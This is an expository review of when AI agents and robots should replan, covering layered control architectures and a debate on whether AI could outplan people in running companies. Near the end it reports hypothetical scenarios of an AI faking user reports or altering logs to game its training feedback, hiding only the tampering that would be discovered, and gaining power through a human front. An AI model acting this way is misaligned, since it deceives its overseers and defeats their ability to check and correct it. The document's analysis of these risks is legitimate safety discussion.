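Researchers have recently run similar experiments on agents built from large language models. Such an agent receives a text description of its situation and replies with an action. It can also write a plan, which stays in its input for the following steps. The agent still receives new observations when it doesn't replan, so it isn't acting open-loop even when its plan is old.

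In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent should write a new plan. One of their environments was Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights off creatures. They told the model Llama-3.3-70B to plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never, and ran each version 100 times.

| How often the agent planned | Average reward | Average tokens written |
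|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step was hardly better than never planning, although the agent wrote about 70 times as much text. The game paused while the agent planned, so lost time cannot explain the small gain.

Paglieri and colleagues think the agent kept changing its plan. They found some support for this in their other environment, where an agent searches for a target in a network and can see only the nearby part. They counted how often the agent backtracked, returning to where it had been two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most and reached the target less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so having a plan made behaviour steadier as long as the agent kept it for a while. But backtracking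 is only indirect evidence that the agent kept changing its plan. The researchers also suggest that long inputs full of reasoning may distract the model from what matters.

The best interval depended on the model. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in the network search when it planned often than when it never planned, or planned about once at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need plans. It also did badly in Crafter when it planned at every step, but part of that result was unrelated to planning, because the model confused the marker for a plan with other markers from its training.

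Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it usually either always planned or never did. Training worked better. The researchers trained the 8B model on 1,024 games that the larger model had played with plans at varying intervals, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its actions earn. The resulting agent decided for itself when to plan. Its average reward was 0.387 with only 1,714 tokens, slightly better than the larger model's best result. Reinforcement learning without the example games gave 0.210, less than the 0.274 of a similar agent that never planned. So planning could help or harm the same small model, depending on how well it had learned to plan.

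In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite effect of replanning frequency. They trained a model of the same size, LLaMA3.1-8B, to plan the whole task and revise the remaining steps after every action. They tested it in BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent follows instructions to find and handle objects. The trained agent succeeded in 68.24% of tasks when it updated the plan at every step, 62.57% when it updated every two steps, and 53.28% when it updated every five. More frequent updates also reduced the average number of steps per task from 24.5 to 15.8.

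This is good evidence that the agent needed fresh plans, but weaker evidence about agents in general. Lu and colleagues had trained the model to revise its plan at every step, so it had no training with the longer intervals. A model trained to keep a plan for five steps might write plans that lasted longer. Another language model judged whether each task had succeeded, but this seems a smaller problem, since its judgments agreed with those of human experts in about 98% of a sample.

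Replanning only after a failure can also be good enough. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent that answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. One kind chose each query after seeing the previous result, while the other wrote out the complete series of queries and replanned only if one failed. The second method is close to the interleaved planning that Agre and Chapman compared to waiting for a car to hit something.

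Across four models and five sets of questions, agents that made full plans and agents that worked step by step were about equally accurate in most comparisons. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, answered 80.4% of one set correctly with full plans and 80.6% step by step. It used about 44,000 input tokens per question with full plans and about 119,000 step by step, because the step-by-step agent processes its instructions and tool descriptions again before every query. Full plans typically reduced input tokens by a factor of two to three.

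There were exceptions in both directions. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, Qwen3 answered 61.5% correctly step by step and only 51.7% with full plans. On two of the database sets, Gemini-3-Flash did better with full plans by 15 and 17 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that, when working step by step, it often followed a failed query with an identical one. On the Wikipedia questions, it repeated a query at least once in 45.5% of cases when working step by step, against 5.9% with full plans. When the researchers made the search tool less reliable, these figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan all the way to the answer leads the model to reconsider its approach, while choosing only the next query makes it easy to retry the last one.

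The trigger for replanning was unusually convenient in these experiments. The databases did not change while the agent was working, and failed queries were obvious and harmless. A query that returned a plausible but wrong answer would not have triggered a new plan. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks of this kind and say that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploration or in very uncertain environments.

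An agent in a changing world needs a different trigger for replanning, because a plan can become bad before any step fails. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) used a simulator in which an agent rescues valuable objects from fire, flood or wind. Many simulators stop the clock while a language model thinks. When the researchers let it run, the agents did much worse. In the fire scenes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saved 77% of the objects' total value with the clock stopped and 10% with it running. It took about 13 seconds per response, so it had time for only four actions on average. GPT-3.5 responded in about 2.5 seconds and fell from 65% to 44%. A simple rule-based agent that needed almost no time stayed at about a third.

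Their planner therefore writes a list of objects to rescue in order, and the agent works through the list without asking for a new one. To decide when the list is out of date, the software computes a staleness score:

Stale = λ(T)·S(T) + λ(A)·S(A) + λ(O)·S(O) + λ(H)·S(H)

The four terms measure the time since the agent made the plan, how far the agent has moved, what has happened to the objects, and how the hazard has spread. The λ values are weights. Changes to valuable objects count for more than changes to less valuable ones. The agent makes a new plan when the score reaches a fixed threshold. This method has the same advantage as the event-driven agents in Tileworld, since calculating the score takes less computation than making a plan.

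Averaged over the three hazards, the agent that planned this way saved 40% of the value, compared with 25% for the best agent that consulted a language model at every decision. It saved 44% when a second language model checked its actions while it moved. These figures compare whole agents, so they don't separate the effect of the staleness score from that of planning several rescues at once. The score also works only if its designer knows in advance which changes matter. If a plan depended on something outside the four terms, the agent would keep following the plan after it had gone bad.

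### Why the results differ

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, concludes that the choice between planning ahead and planning step by step depends on how uncertain the environment is, though it notes that nobody has yet tested this cleanly. This conclusion fits several of the results above. Full plans worked for databases that stayed the same, bold agents did better than cautious ones when Tileworld changed slowly and worse when it changed quickly, and plans quickly lost their value in a burning room.

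The rate of change can't explain everything, though. In both the network search and BabyAI, little happens unless the agent acts, and the agent sees only what is near it. Yet replanning at every step was harmful in the network search and best in BabyAI. In worlds like these, a plan goes out of date mainly because the agent discovers something or makes a mistake. How quickly this happens depends on the plan as well as on the world. Paglieri and colleagues point out that plans go out of date sooner when they name exact moves rather than a general aim, and when the planner is less accurate.

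The tokens and time that planning uses explain some of the remaining differences. The agent has to read and write the tokens, and it loses time when the environment keeps changing while it plans. Lost time was the main problem in the rescue simulator. In BabyAI, planning time didn't count towards the success rate, so the agent could replan as often as it liked without penalty.

The harm from switching plans probably explains why constant replanning hurt performance in Crafter, even though the game did not advance while the agent planned. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that this harm grows with the frequency of planning and shrinks as the plans get better. A receding-horizon controller is partly protected because it scores each new plan against what is left of the old one. The untrained agent in Crafter was told to look at its old plan before writing a new one, but nothing made it check that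 the new one was better. The BabyAI agent was trained with rewards for both good plans and efficient task completion, and it revised its plan instead of starting afresh. This may be why it could replan at every step without going back and forth between plans. That explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their tasks and the kinds of plan the agents wrote.

If the guess is right, better planners should be able to replan more often without harming themselves. But this applies only to the harm from switching that is caused by poor plans. The supplier who has prepared parts for 120 units loses money when the order drops to 80, even if the new schedule is perfect. An AI directing a company could perhaps make a new plan every minute with almost no effort, but its staff and suppliers would still need time to change their work. It would therefore often do better to keep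 the near part of its plan fixed and revise the rest.

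## Layered architectures that combine slow planning with fast reaction

However often an agent replans, it can't respond to anything that happens faster than it can plan. A layered architecture lets simpler, faster software respond while the planner is still working. Around 1990, at least three groups of roboticists added a planner to robots with fast reactions so that they could give the robots new tasks without rewriting their programs. According to Gat, who worked on one of these designs, the groups worked more or less independently and arrived at very similar three-part architectures.

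### Sorting software by what it remembers

Gat thinks there is a reason these architectures have three layers. Anything a robot stores can stop matching the world, but a robot that stores nothing has to rely on its current sensor readings, even when they are wrong. He therefore divides the software into one layer that stores nothing, one that stores information about the past, and one that predicts the future.

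In ATLANTIS, Gat's architecture, the controller runs feedback loops, such as one that keeps the robot a fixed distance from a wall. The sequencer decides which loops should run at any moment, and the deliberator does slow work such as planning. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues describe a closely related design, 3T, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*.

| ATLANTIS name | 3T name | What it stores | Typical cycle in 3T |
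|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Skill layer | Almost nothing | Milliseconds |
| Sequencer | Sequencing layer | Memories of the past | Tenths of a second |
| Deliberator | Planning layer | Predictions of the future | Seconds to tens of seconds |

The controller has to finish each computation within a short, fixed time, or the feedback loop may become unstable. Any state it stores should expire quickly, so that an error in it can't affect the robot's behavior for long.

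The controller must also detect its own failures so that the layers above can respond. Gat considers it impossible to write algorithms that never fail on a real robot, so he asks for algorithms that always detect their failures. A wall-following loop that loses the wall without signaling it is dangerous, because the sequencer will continue as if the robot were still following the wall.

The sequencer uses its memory to select what to do next instead of working through a list of loops, because any loop may turn out differently than intended. For example, its memory can record whether a robot at a door with an empty gripper has just dropped something.

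In 3T, the sequencer has a library of routines, each with several methods for different circumstances. A routine for docking with a spacecraft approaches the site, attaches with a magnet if the hull contains iron or with a gripper if it doesn't, and then waits for the skill layer to signal that the robot has docked. Because the routine selects the attachment method, the planner only needs to include a step such as "attach at site".

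### Fast and slow compared with what?

Gat measures speed against the rate at which the environment changes. A computation belongs in the deliberator if the robot may have to switch between feedback loops several times before the result is ready. The deliberator usually handles planning, but on a robot with a weak processor it could also analyse camera images.

If the world changed slowly enough, or the planner were fast enough, the planner could run inside the controller, and the design would be equivalent to sense-plan-act. In 1998, Gat wrote that nobody had built planners fast enough for this in realistic environments. Twenty years later, the legged robot Cheetah 3 could replan fast enough to control its feet, but only by limiting its plans to half a second ahead. Choosing a route across a building would still require a slower planner.

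The same comparison applies to software agents. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes environments that stay fixed while a language model reasons from environments that keep changing. Coding and most computer use are of the first kind. A slow model doesn't need a fast reactive layer for these tasks, but it would need one to drive a car.

### Plans or answers

3T and ATLANTIS differ in which layer is in charge. In 3T, the planner makes a plan, chooses a routine for each step, and monitors the results. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and calls the deliberator for particular decisions, such as which route to take. The two approaches can also be combined, as in the autonomous spacecraft software Gat mentions, where an ATLANTIS-style sequencer requests a complete plan and then executes it.

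A planner that monitors execution can detect when a repair made by a lower layer affects the rest of the plan. Bonasso and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that inspected and repaired a space station while users introduced faults. When an attachment point failed, the sequencer chose another from a list. The planner sometimes detected that the new point was also convenient for the next job, and dropped the move it had planned in between. A deliberator that only responds to queries would miss this unless the sequencer sent one, but it doesn't use computing time on plans that nobody needs.

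The simulated robot passed a problem up to the planner only when the lower layers couldn't handle it. If one arm failed, the sequencer used the other, and the planner reassigned the arms for later tasks. A worse fault could make the planner cancel all the work at one site. After enough faults, the planner abandoned the whole plan and sent the robot back to its dock.

A real robot that navigated an office building used the planner in a similar way. If a hallway was blocked, the planner looked for another route and checked whether the robot could still meet its deadlines. If the detour was too long, the robot gave up the goal and went back to report failure.

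The people who built these systems wrote the accounts, and none compares a layered robot with the same robot running only one layer. The accounts show that dividing the work between layers can succeed, but not how much it helps.

### Alfred at the 1993 contest

Gat's most detailed example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot twelve inches across with a ring of twelve sonars. It competed in two events at a 1993 contest held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

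Alfred's controller had fewer than 200 lines of code. It slowed the robot when an obstacle was near, stopped it when one was very near, and backed it up after a collision. If the obstacle was to one side, the controller turned the robot the other way. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a side, so the sequencing code turned the robot one way and then the other, through wider and wider angles, until it could move forward.

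The wall-following loop shows how a controller can detect its own failure. When a sonar echo fails to return, the wall suddenly seems far away, and a simple loop would turn towards it and hit it. Alfred's loop rejected any reading much larger than the last known distance and returned to the heading of the last good reading. If Alfred travelled two metres without another good reading, it stopped.

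In the "escape from the office" event, the robot had to leave a furnished room and cross an open area full of boxes. A door would open in one of three known places, one to three minutes after the start. Alfred wandered for a minute to work out where it was, then went to the middle of the room and headed for each possible door in turn, moving on if it hadn't got out within a time limit. This took a good memory but no planning, and Alfred came second.

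In "deliver the coffee", Alfred had an accurate map of a maze but didn't know where in the maze it was. It found something that might be a wall and followed it for two metres to make sure. It then kept following the wall and recorded every turn, while the deliberator compared the turns with the map until only one place fitted. Alfred then followed the deliberator's planned paths to search the places where the coffeepot might be and to reach the delivery point. It had no sensor that could recognize a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when it was close to the pot. It was the only robot to complete the event.

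One person wrote all the code specific to the contest in three days. The deliberator needed only simple exhaustive searches, which Gat admits were trivial by AI standards. He thinks the architecture's main attraction is that a trivial planner was enough because the sequencer handled so many complications.

The contest was a better test than a demonstration in the builder's own laboratory, because the organizers chose the tasks and other teams competed. But the robots also had different hardware and programmers, so Alfred's success can't be credited to its architecture alone.

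The boundaries between Alfred's layers were also less neat than they appear in the design. Gat would ideally have put the response to a collision in the sequencer, but he put it in the controller because a collision left the motors under mechanical stress and the robot had to back up as quickly as possible. Designers relied on experience to decide where to divide the layers, and they had no theory to show whether a particular division was safe.

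### A theory of layers

In *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture*, the control theorists Matni, Ames and Doyle (2024) start from the problem of finding a controller that completes a task while obeying the laws of physics and all the safety limits. This is usually too hard to solve in one piece, so they divide it by giving each layer its own version of the robot's path.

In the running example used by Matni and colleagues, a robot has to visit the middle of a square area and then one corner. The top layer plans a path across a grid of 14 by 14 cells, the middle layer turns this into a smooth curve, and the bottom layer moves the robot along the curve. If the three paths had to agree exactly, the problem would be as hard as it was without the layers, so Matni and colleagues let them differ. To allow for the difference, the middle layer keeps the curve at least 0.05 units from any limit,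 because the robot is assumed to stay within that distance of the curve in each direction.

This works only if the bottom layer really is that accurate. Matni and colleagues give a theorem for one common case, in which an upper layer sends safe velocities to a faster layer that tries to match them. Let *h* be the distance to an obstacle. A safety filter in the upper layer changes the requested velocity as little as possible so that

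dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The robot may therefore approach the obstacle at a speed of at most α times the remaining distance. If α is 0.5 per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at 4 metres and 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre.

The robot won't match the requested velocity exactly. Suppose the fast layer reduces the error *e* exponentially, so that after *t* seconds it is no more than M·e^(−λt) times its initial size. The theorem guarantees that the robot never hits the obstacle if λ is greater than α and the robot starts with

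h(0) ≥ K·M·|e(0)| / (λ − α)

K is a limit on how quickly *h* can change as the robot moves, and is 1 when *h* is a plain distance. With M = 1 and an initial error of 1 metre per second, the robot has to start at least half a metre from the obstacle if λ is 2.5, and at least ten metres away if λ is 0.6. If λ is 0.4, the theorem guarantees nothing, because it requires the fast layer to remove errors faster than the safety filter lets the robot use up its remaining distance.

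Such a result is attractive because the upper layer can plan without details of how the robot works. Matni and colleagues describe experiments in which a drone and a four-legged robot, which have very different mechanics, avoided obstacles using the same simple model in the upper layer. Another experiment used a commercial robot arm whose built-in controllers the engineers could not access.

The theorem assumes an accurate model of the robot and no disturbances, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about brittleness. Matni and colleagues say that allowing for disturbances and modelling errors systematically is an important open problem. Engineers have partial solutions. In a test on a heavy truck, they used a stricter safety condition that allowed for differences between the simple model and the real vehicle. The truck kept a safe distance from the vehicle in front, which it failed to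 do with its ordinary cruise controller. But nobody has a general method for deciding how many layers a system should have or what information the layers should exchange.

### How closely can a fast layer follow a slow plan?

The theorem assumes that the fast layer is accurate. *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2025) shows how to design a fast layer and compute how far it can stray from the plan.

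One example is a simulated robot in a maze. The planner uses a simple model in which it can set the robot's acceleration directly, and it updates its choice once a second. The real robot can change its acceleration only gradually, so it lags behind whenever the plan turns a corner. If the planner doesn't account for this lag, the planned path may stay inside the corridors while the robot cuts through a wall.

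When the robot and the plan start together, the largest possible distance between them is

ε = γ·u(max)

where u(max) is the strongest acceleration the planner may request, and γ depends on the two models, the tracking controller and how often it runs. The planner then treats the corridors as narrower by ε on each side.

The narrowest corridor in the maze is 0.75 units wide. If the tracking controller runs once a second, ε is 0.83 and the planner has no safe path. If it runs twice a second, ε is at most 0.23, which leaves a strip at least 0.29 wide down the middle of the corridor. Doubling the speed of the lower layer therefore made the task possible without a faster planner. It also reduced the acceleration that the planner could request, though Stamouli and colleagues attribute this to their method of calculation and hope to improve it.

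The guarantee holds only if both models are linear, which means that doubling all the inputs doubles the response. The controller must be able to measure the system's state directly and stabilize it, and the detailed system must be able to reproduce the simple one's motion. There must also be some room left after the planner has narrowed its limits. The robot is guaranteed to stay out of the walls only at the moments when the planner updates, once a second in this case, although in the simulation it was also safe between updates. Stamouli and colleagues leave nonlinear systems and disturbances for future work.

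Both results therefore cover the mismatch between a simple plan and a complicated machine, which is a predictable kind of error, but not surprises such as a person stepping into the corridor. The theory supports layering as a way to use a crude model safely, but the case for using it to handle surprises still rests mainly on experiments.

### Taking a layer away

A good experiment would compare a layered system with versions that remove one layer or give it less to do. Grandia, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions and Model Predictive Control*, did something close to this with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had to trot across irregularly placed stepping stones. A planner chose the motion of the body and legs over a short horizon, and a faster controller turned this into forces at the joints. Grandia and colleagues varied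 which of the two had to keep the feet within the edges of the stones.

| Which layer respected the edges | Steps taken | Missteps |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 140 | 0 |
| Planner only | 140 | 6 |
| Fast controller only | 28 | 5 |

When only the fast controller enforced the rule, the robot soon lost its balance, because the planner would send a foot towards a gap and the controller had to correct it abruptly at the last moment. When only the planner enforced the rule, the robot crossed all the stones, and its missteps were on average only 2.5 millimetres over the edge. Planning ahead kept the robot upright, and the fast controller made the final foot placements more precise.

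The two layers also worked better when they used the same form of the rule. In another version, the planner only had to make each foot land on a stone, while the controller also restricted the foot's path through the air. This version had no missteps, but the controller repeatedly had to depart from plans that broke the limits on that path. The feet spent 2.6 seconds outside those limits, compared with 0.4 seconds when the planner used them too.

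These counts come from simulation, although Matni and colleagues present them as experimental results. Grandia and colleagues also ran the full system on the real robot, with the planner at 30 cycles a second and the controller at 400. They report that it rarely broke the limits, but they had mapped the ground in advance and kept the planned footholds five centimetres inside the real edges. They did not repeat the comparison on the real robot.

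### Two language models at once

Language models have a similar problem with speed. A model that reasons at length gives better answers to hard problems, but the situation may have changed by the time it finishes. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a fast agent, a slow agent and a combination of the two.

The experiments used three games that don't wait for the player. In Freeway the agent crosses a road with moving cars, in Snake it eats apples that appear and disappear, and in Overcooked it prepares dishes with a partner who acts independently. The experiments measured time in tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, so that hardware differences wouldn't affect the results. For example, the game might advance every 8,000 tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, which is to keep moving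 in Freeway and Snake and to stand still in Overcooked.

The reactive agent had to choose an action within every step. The planning agent could reason across several steps and then carry out a series of actions. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both processes in parallel. Its planning process reasoned about a snapshot of the game. Near the end of each step, its reactive process read the current state and whatever the planner had written so far, then chose an action. The reactive process didn't have to wait for a finished plan, which is an important difference from 3T.

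In one position in Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself, hitting an obstacle three steps later. The planning agent worked out that the apple was a trap, but it was still reasoning about a position from two steps earlier, so its snake kept moving. The combined agent used the planner's warning to turn towards a safer apple.

Averaged over the games, with 1 as the best possible score, the results were:

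| Agent | Easy to hard games | Low to high time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.89 to 0.15 | Roughly constant |
| Planning | – | 0.92 to 0.05 |
| Combined | 0.88 to 0.50 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

The combination did much better than each agent in the conditions that suited that agent least. It gained almost nothing when the games were easy or there was plenty of time, as one would expect if layers help only when a task needs both speed and foresight. Its scores still fell by more than a third under both kinds of difficulty, so combining the agents only reduced the problem.

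Wen and colleagues also tried to get both slow planning and fast reaction from a single process. They stopped a reasoning model when time ran out, but it often hadn't chosen an action by then, and it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary fast model. They also had the planner write a small program that would react to events on its own. This helped in Freeway, which has a simple solution, but in the other two games it did worse than having the planner list its actions.

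The test has some limits. Wen and colleagues designed both the games and the combined agent. For part of each step, that agent runs two models while the others run one, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computing. They report that the advantage also appeared when they measured real time instead of tokens. All three games also have fixed rules and give feedback on every step, which makes it fairly easy for a fast process to check whether the plan still makes sense.

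### What the lower layers have to manage alone

In a layered architecture, the lower layers must be able to control the robot without the planner for at least as long as it takes to make a new plan. Several robots built with 3T never used a planner. One of them, Chip, collected trash from the floor using only the lower two layers. According to its builders, it picked up hundreds of pieces over many trials and ran for several hours without difficulty. A planner added to such a robot can be slow, and sometimes wrong, without putting the robot in immediate danger. ANYmal's fast controller could not manage the stepping stones without its planner, so the planner had to keep up with every stride.

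A slow plan also has to stay valid until the next one is ready, and good lower layers make this much more likely. The robot discussed earlier needs 15 minutes to plan in a corridor where somebody gets in its way once a minute on average. If every such event spoils the plan, a new plan is almost never still good when it is ready. If the lower layers can steer around 90% of these people without affecting the plan, events that spoil it arrive every ten minutes on average. The chance that the plan is still good then rises to 22%, even though planning takes just as long. If the lower layers can handle 99%, the chance is 86%.

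A layered architecture works only if the plan leaves the lower layers enough freedom. A robot told to "go to the elevator" can steer around a person in the corridor, but a robot following a fixed list of wheel movements can't. Bonasso and colleagues recommend planning at the highest possible level of abstraction, partly because the planner then has fewer possibilities to search. But an abstract step is useful only if a lower layer can carry it out and recognize when it has failed.

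The lower layers still won't be able to handle some events, and what happens then depends on whether the agent can safely wait. A robot in a blocked hallway can stand still while the planner looks for another route, but the snake keeps moving even if the planner hasn't decided where it should go.

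## Two views on whether the answer carries over to organizations

A company works somewhat like a layered robot. Its head sets goals for the year, while the staff who deal with customers and suppliers react to events without waiting for new instructions. People disagree about how much superior intelligence would help if an AI took over the top layer, where results come back most slowly. Barak and Edelman think it would bring little advantage there. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, replied under their essay that the advantage could be large.

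### Why strategy might have a ceiling

Barak and Edelman classify goals as short-term or long-term by whether anyone can judge the finished product on its own merits. An engineer designing a bridge has a short-term goal, even if the bridge must stand for a century, because other engineers can check the design before anyone builds it. Someone choosing a strategy to maximize a company's value over the next decade has a long-term goal.

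They argue against the scenario in which AI takes control from humanity. They say a powerful AI with long-term goals would not be enough for this to happen, because in several key fields the only powerful AIs would have to be ones with such goals. Otherwise people could use AIs with short-term goals to write software, find security holes and test designs, and the AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who had these tools.

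Whether it could do so depends partly on how much further ahead it can see. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every month, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. A forecaster can then see about ten months ahead. A rival who measures the present a thousand times more precisely can see twenty months ahead, and one who measures it a million times more precisely can see thirty. Barak and Edelman expect the same general pattern for companies and countries, and they think macroeconomic forecasting already shows it. They don't claim that the formula holds exactly.

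Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance because it is very easy, like tic-tac-toe, or very hard, like forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. They suspect that some human behaviour is as unpredictable as the weather. Single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, and if this affects what people do, an AI would find it harder to manipulate anyone precisely over a long period, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how much chaos matters in the brain as a whole. They also note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. That can be enough for a business, since an insurer can make money without knowing which houses will burn down.

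The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put more weight on how slowly the world responds. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect organizations to take years or decades to change how they work. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, needed long experience on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is chance. If they are right, an AI running a company could think much faster than its competitors and still have to wait as long as they do for customers and regulators.

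### The AI advisor and the AI CEO

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human CEO and AI engineers and advisors, and the other run entirely by AIs.

In the human-led firm, an AI advisor simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one. It has to explain how the decision would improve something people can understand and measure, such as revenue. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human CEO decides, and can later check whether market share rose.

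Barak and Edelman compare an AI CEO that chooses a whole strategy, but can't briefly explain why it is good, to a chess program that sacrifices its queen. The only justification for the sacrifice may be that the program has a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. If the opponent has three sensible replies to each move, a ten-move strategy has to cover 59,049 sequences. The company might see no measurable improvement until the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would do this, because people often disagree, even in hindsight, about how good a human CEO was. They also expect such strategies to work badly outside chess, where there are many more surprises.

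An AI would also have trouble learning these strategies by trial and error. Suppose it receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, from which no plan reaches the goal. The AI gets through 100 steps about 13% of the time, but through 500 steps only about once in 24,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games and return to any position to try a different move, but a company can't go back and redo a decision.

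This part of the argument is dated. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. Researchers have since used it to train language-model agents. But the agents in Crafter and BabyAI also learned in simulations that researchers could restart, so they don't show that an AI could learn ten-year strategies in the same way.

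The evidence from Swedish CEOs, who scored only moderately above average on army entrance tests, is weaker still. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. This would follow only if companies cared about little else. Suppose companies give equal weight to intelligence and fifteen other qualities, all independent and normally distributed, and appoint only people whose total is in the top 0.1%. Those people would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the Swedish figure for heads of large companies. Yet more intelligence would help them just as much as more of any other quality.

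Edelman, who comments on the forum LessWrong as benedelman, conceded that the point about CEOs might be the weakest in the essay. He said good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term strategy is very hard to find, and that this was a major source of his uncertainty. He added that even if smarter CEOs would do better, human CEOs might get the same improvement from short-term AI tools.

### Resources that accumulate

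Kosoy thinks the essay misapplies chaos theory. Chaos makes the past irrelevant in a system that stays within a limited range of states, as the weather does, because the probabilities of those states eventually settle into a fixed pattern wherever the system started. But a company's resources and a country's technology don't have to stay within a fixed range. Economic output and technology have been growing for a long time and are still far from the limits that physics must eventually impose. An agent that gains resources this year may therefore still benefit decades later, even if it can't predict the details of what happens in between.

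Suppose one firm grows on average two percentage points a year faster than its rival, while luck moves the gap between them by about ten points in either direction each year. Ignoring compounding, the better firm is ahead after one year 58% of the time. After 25 years, its expected lead is 50 points, and luck has also moved the gap by about 50 points, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The better firm is then ahead 84% of the time. Neither firm has to predict anything more than a year ahead. But the example assumes that the rival never copies what makes the better firm grow faster, and Barak and Edelman's human-led firm would have good tools for finding that out.

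Barak replied that a growing system has a predictable part and a chaotic part. In his view, a simple rule captures the predictable part about as well as anything can, and the chaotic part is noise in the long run. He thinks complex rules do worse because they are more sensitive to noise. He referred to theorems about this in the analysis of Boolean functions, which studies rules that turn yes-or-no inputs into yes-or-no answers.

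Suppose a strategist must make a decision based on eleven yes-or-no reports, each wrong 10% of the time. If the right decision depends on whether most of the true answers are yes or no, the strategist will get it right about 82% of the time. If the situation is so intricate that changing any one fact reverses the right decision, this falls to about 54%, barely better than a coin toss. A more intelligent strategist would do no better, because the errors are in the reports.

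Kosoy said she would look into this mathematics but found the claim suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. She pointed out that many processes go on at once at different speeds. A fast process can settle, and the level it settles at then influences a slower one. For example, a company's weekly sales may settle soon after it sets its prices, and the resulting profit determines how quickly it can build factories. A planner can work backwards from the slow process by deciding how many factories it wants in ten years, working out the profit it needs each year, and then choosing this month's prices. It doesn't need to predict sales in any particular week nine years from now.

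This resembles the division of work in a layered robot, and it similarly depends on the fast process settling before the slow one has changed much. If the company needs a year to learn how profitable its prices are, the market may have changed by then.

Kosoy's argument gives a good reason to think that long-range planning can be useful in an unpredictable world, but it doesn't show that an AI would be better at it than people with AI tools. Barak's reply still leaves room for a powerful AI to have an advantage. If simple rules work best over long periods, an AI could still gain an advantage by following one more consistently, or on a larger scale, than its competitors.

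They also disagreed about whether an AI could get to the top of an organization. Barak thought most people would keep an AI out of power unless it were better than human leaders by a huge margin. Kosoy answered that it could pose as a human or use a human as a front, and that many people would volunteer for this role if it brought them money and status. A front might solve the problem of trust, but if the AI learned about the organization only through that person, they would be another source of late or false reports.

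### An AI that learns from quick feedback

*Mechanism 1*, a long comment under Barak and Edelman's essay, describes how an AI could be dangerous without being good at strategy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to have written it, since benedelman's reply credits the commenter with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which is by Christiano.

In Christiano's example, a company wants an AI to write good code. The AI has learned about code, servers and users from quick experiments, and may be worse than a person at long-term planning. The company can judge its work by reading the code and the AI's explanations, or by running the code and seeing what users say in the first hour. Christiano expects companies to feel pressure to run the code because the test is so useful. But training on the results also rewards the AI for making them look good, for example by faking user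 reports or altering logs.

The company may discover the tampering much later, perhaps because users don't come back, and train the AI not to do it again. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that the company would eventually discover, which gives it a longer-term goal than anyone intended. If the company keeps training away the problems it can correct, a problem it can't correct may remain. Christiano very roughly guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

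In this story, delay is mainly a problem for the people in charge. The AI gets its results within an hour, while the company learns what went wrong much later.

Another commenter asked how an AI trained only on short tasks could understand long-term planning. Christiano answered that language models learn to predict the next word and still acquire a reasonable understanding of how events develop over long periods. This is a fair answer about knowledge, but an AI could know how companies usually develop without being able to run one using reports that arrive late.

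Barak replied under *Mechanism 1* that a company's leaders would choose the strategy and give developers clear measures to improve, such as how fast a website responds. Separate AIs would write the code, test it and evaluate the results, each with its own objective. An engineer would have to say how much new code would reduce the delay for users. Nobody would accept an argument that depended on how competitors would respond, how the company would respond to them, and so on until the company dominated the market.

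Christiano agreed that companies would probably divide the work this way and was fairly optimistic about it. But he compared the people in charge to someone who knows nothing about software overseeing senior engineers at Amazon, all of whom care only about looking good that day. He thought people get good results from experts mainly by building trust over long periods, not by settling the experts' technical arguments.

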